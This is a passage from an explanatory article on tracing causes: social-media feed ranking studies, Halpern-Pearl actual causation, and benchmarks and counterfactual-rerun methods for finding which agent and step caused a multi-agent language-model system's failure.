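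The simulation can't replace the missing experiment. Pisani and colleagues take the number of posts by each politician and outlet from the historical record, so nobody in the model posts differently when the ranking changes. That leaves out the response that matters most in the example of the angry commentator. Simulated users also can't start retweeting an account that they didn't retweet the month before. The model's monthly estimates of segregation correlated with the real ones at 0.61, but there was no month in which everyone had a chronological feed. The model also doesn't include attitudes, so it can't show whether less segregated audiences would be less hostile.

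### Why published source code does not settle it

X had published source code for its platform a few months before Gauthier and colleagues began their study, but they still had to collect the first 100 posts from hundreds of people's feeds to find out that the algorithm favoured conservative content.

Code sets out the ranking steps, but the feed also depends on the weights the models have learned, what people have posted and whom each user follows. The feed can therefore favor one political side even if the code never mentions politics. For example, if conservative activists attracted more replies, a rule that rewarded posts likely to get replies would rank their posts higher. The company can also change the system after publishing the code, and Gauthier and colleagues say it could have done so during their study without their knowledge.

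Someone with the code, the learned weights and all the data could rerun the ranking for one user with a single rule removed and see exactly which posts would have appeared instead. But as with the loan model, the rerun covers only the software, so it can't show whether that user would have thought differently about Ukraine after reading those posts.

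## Tracing one failure to one step

The feed experiments measured average effects across many people. After a wrong payment or an accident, people usually want to know which part of the system caused that one failure. Average effects can't show this, because a component that improves most results may still have caused the bad one.

Suppose an online shop uses a team of language-model agents to handle complaints. These are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. The shop owes a customer €20 for a late delivery. One agent reads last year's policy and sets the amount at €15. Another confuses the customer with someone of the same name, so the shop pays €15 to the wrong person.

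### Would it have failed anyway?

Under the but-for test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which concern compensation for harm.

| Errors corrected | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | €15 to the wrong person | Failure |
| Policy only | €20 to the wrong person | Failure |
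| Customer only | €15 to the right person | Failure |
| Both | €20 to the right person | Success |

Correcting either error alone would not have prevented the failure, so by this test neither error caused it. This is overdetermination, as in the lender's network, where two units each detected missed payments.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* proposes a definition of actual causation (the causation of one particular event) that can handle such cases. It describes a system with equations, here failure = max(policy error, customer error), where 1 means that the error or failure occurred. Early versions of the definition let an analyst apply the but-for test in an altered situation, within certain limits. If the second agent had found the right customer, the outcome would have depended on the policy error alone, so the policy error counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does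 the customer error.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the rule stricter. The analyst may still hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. If X had the value x and the outcome φ occurred, X = x is a cause of φ when

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

This means that φ would not have occurred if X had been x′ while some set of other variables, W, kept its actual values w. X may consist of several events, but all of them must be needed. The policy error alone isn't the cause, because the customer error would still have made the payment fail. The payment would have succeeded if neither error had occurred, so the two errors together are the cause and each is only part of it.

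Holding actual facts fixed also helps when one cause acts before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. No actual fact we could hold fixed makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw in the same way.

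These verdicts depend on which variables the analyst includes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) notes that one event may be a cause of another in one causal model but not in another. For the shop, the simplest solution is to describe the outcome in more detail. The policy error caused the wrong amount, and the customer error caused the payment to go to the wrong person. Both claims pass the ordinary but-for test. Halpern doesn't claim that the modified definition is the right one, and knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is.

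### Naming the agent and the step

The shop can at least read every message its agents exchanged, and it will need to, because agents often fail without any error message. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If there are several, it uses the earliest.

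Whether an error is decisive depends on how we treat the steps after the corrected one. Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps unchanged and make the later ones correct. If the shop's policy error came first, it is the decisive error, because correcting it also corrects the later choice of customer. But taken literally, this rule could also select a harmless early mistake, since correcting it removes every later mistake too. If we instead correct only one step and leave the other error in place, neither error is decisive.

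Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead trace a failure to the earliest point at which it became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and the agent responsible for checking it misses the error, the blame falls on the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. The two rules can therefore assign the same failure to different agents.

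Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failures of 127 agent systems to test whether a language model could find decisive errors. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. The researchers then gave the logs to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o.

When GPT-4o saw the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only about 9%. Its accuracy on steps was highest, at 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake. Random guessing would average about 21% for agents and 12% for steps.

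The methods were better at finding patterns over many failures. On logs from the one hand-built system in the dataset, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use that result to choose which agent to improve, even though it wouldn't explain a particular failure.

### Planted errors and natural failures

By late 2026, a trained method could find the exact step that caused a failure in most cases on one benchmark but not on another. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each step by the words and word fragments in it. It learns a weight for each of these features by comparing the faulty step with other steps in the same run. The result is a linear model that scores each step in a new log by the weighted sum of its features and picks the step with the highest score.

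| | Who&When Pro | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|
| Source of failures | Errors planted in successful runs | Natural failures |
| Source of the correct answer | The planted error | Experts' judgement |
| Failures used | 6,257 | 218 |
| Average steps to choose from | About 6 | About 27 |
| Exact step, random guessing | About 31% | About 9% |
| Exact step, RecordRoute | 90.86% | 27.06% |

The first benchmark has a firmer basis for its answers. Its creators injected one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant contains failures that arose without injected errors.

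The gap of 64 percentage points can't all be due to this difference. TraceElephant's logs are also longer, it has far fewer training examples, and its experts followed the rule about inevitable failure. Planting errors in the three agent systems that TraceElephant uses would give a fairer comparison.

RecordRoute's high score may also depend partly on how planted errors look. It still found 86.75% of them after Duan and colleagues masked the content words and left out the task, which suggests that it relies heavily on features other than the subject matter. On agent frameworks it had not seen in training, its accuracy fell to 49.03%, slightly below the 49.38% that always naming the last step would have scored.

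Chen and colleagues reported higher scores on TraceElephant than RecordRoute's 27.06%. Their language-model agent reached 30.3% when it could search the complete log, and 33.3% when it could also rerun the system. Their methods had the correct answer to each task, so the scores aren't directly comparable with RecordRoute's, but they still missed about two-thirds of the steps.

### Why reading the log is not enough

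An early error can reappear in many later steps. If the policy agent writes "€15", the payment agent and the agent that emails the customer will probably repeat it. All three messages are then wrong, but only the first agent misread the policy. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model that treats the steps before an action separately from the steps after it. Earlier steps help show whether the action was reasonable at the time, while later ones show its possible consequences.

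Chen and colleagues correctly located 8% of the decisive errors made early in runs of Magentic-One, one of the systems in TraceElephant, and 52% of those made late. Early errors often concerned the plan, and their effects took time to appear.

Experts can also disagree about the cause. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In one of the paper's examples, analysts disagree because they have different views of how the agents should have approached the task. One expects them to search the web first, while another accepts writing code first.

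The experts could mark any number of steps, so some of this disagreement may concern minor mistakes. But the disagreement still supports In and colleagues' objection to benchmarks that accept only one answer. In the shop's case, one expert might name the policy error and another the customer error, and such a benchmark would mark one of them wrong.

In and colleagues also found that language models did much better than chance at ranking the steps the experts had marked. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse than they are. That is plausible if the goal is to match expert opinion. But the experts, like the models, had only read the logs, so agreement between them doesn't confirm that either has found the cause.

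A log records what happened and in what order, but not what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier study in which failed checks were also frequent in successful runs. An investigator who finds a failed check in the shop's log therefore still has to find out whether it contributed to the failure.

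### Correcting a step and running the rest again

The direct way to test whether a suspected step caused a failure is to return the system to its state just before that step, replace the action, and let the agents continue. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated back office for an online retailer. They gave 13 language models the logs of 62 failed runs and let each model choose one step and one replacement action per run. The original agent then continued five times from each replacement.

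Agents produce different outputs on different runs, so some reruns succeed by luck. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% succeeded. They therefore subtract the success rate of reruns that repeat the agent's original action at the same step:

causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. No difference between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model could repair.

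One failed run had 44 steps and ended with a missing or incomplete email to the customer. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. The agent succeeded in four or five of five reruns with each rewrite, compared with one of five when it repeated the original email. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five reruns failed. Three of five reruns succeeded with the original refund. The agent wrote the email again in these reruns and often got it right, so the bad email in the recorded run was partly bad luck.

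Two models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the number of successes from none to three out of five. Even if the lookup made no difference, there would be a one in twelve chance of all three successes falling among the corrected runs, so five reruns of each kind are too few to be sure. Still, a failure can have more than one step where a correction would help, so Canale and Soulis treat their score as a measure of repair, which need not identify the earliest cause.

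Rerunning without a comparison can be misleading. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. This is reasonable if the steps after the replacement are deterministic. But if the agents would succeed 20% of the time anyway, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of five useless replacements will be followed by success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead draws a new action from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

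Repeated runs don't solve the problem of two sufficient errors. Suppose the shop's policy error comes at step 3 and the customer error at step 8, and the second agent confuses the two customers in 60% of runs. Correcting step 3 gives a 40% success rate, because step 8 then runs again and sometimes goes well. Correcting step 8 never helps, because the wrong amount is already in place. The policy error looks much more important, but only because it came first. An investigator who also corrected both steps in the same run would find that the customer error mattered too.

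These reruns estimate how often the team would succeed after a correction. To find out what would have happened in the recorded run with that correction, the investigator also has to reproduce the run's random draws, as with the loan model.

### What the system has to record

A transcript of the agents' messages is not enough for any of this. Chen and colleagues recorded these details for every run:

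- the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code
- the order of the steps and which agent took each one
- everything each agent received as input before it acted
- each agent's output, and the requests to and replies from its tools

Inputs matter because an agent may have made a sensible decision with bad information. If the payment agent received only the figure "€15", it couldn't have noticed that the policy was out of date. Without the inputs and system information, the language-model agent's accuracy in naming the step fell from 30% to 17%. The Who&When logs contain only outputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that developers couldn't reliably use them to find the cause of at least 21% of the failures.

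To rerun the system, investigators also need a copy of its state, including files, databases and any random processes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that part of this state is easy to miss. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times and continued with fixed rules instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

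The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. Once the researchers saved and restored the position, every difference disappeared. The final result of the task was the same throughout, so the omission did no harm here, but they did not measure whether it would affect language-model agents. Comparing a restored run with the original before changing anything can catch such mistakes. Canale and Soulis do this by repeating all the earlier actions and checking that every response matches exactly before they make a correction.

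Investigators may be unable to replay a failure exactly if the model runs on another company's servers. They then have to compare success rates over many runs. They also need a model that behaves like the one that failed, which may be hard to find if the provider has since replaced it.

If an error has already changed something outside the conversation, correcting the messages does not undo that change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began with a correct copy of the software, but 36.5% when they had to build on the results of earlier repairs. Likewise, deleting the shop's wrong payment from an agent's message history would not return the money. To find out what would have happened without the payment, the investigator has to restart from before it, in a copy of the system where no real money moves.
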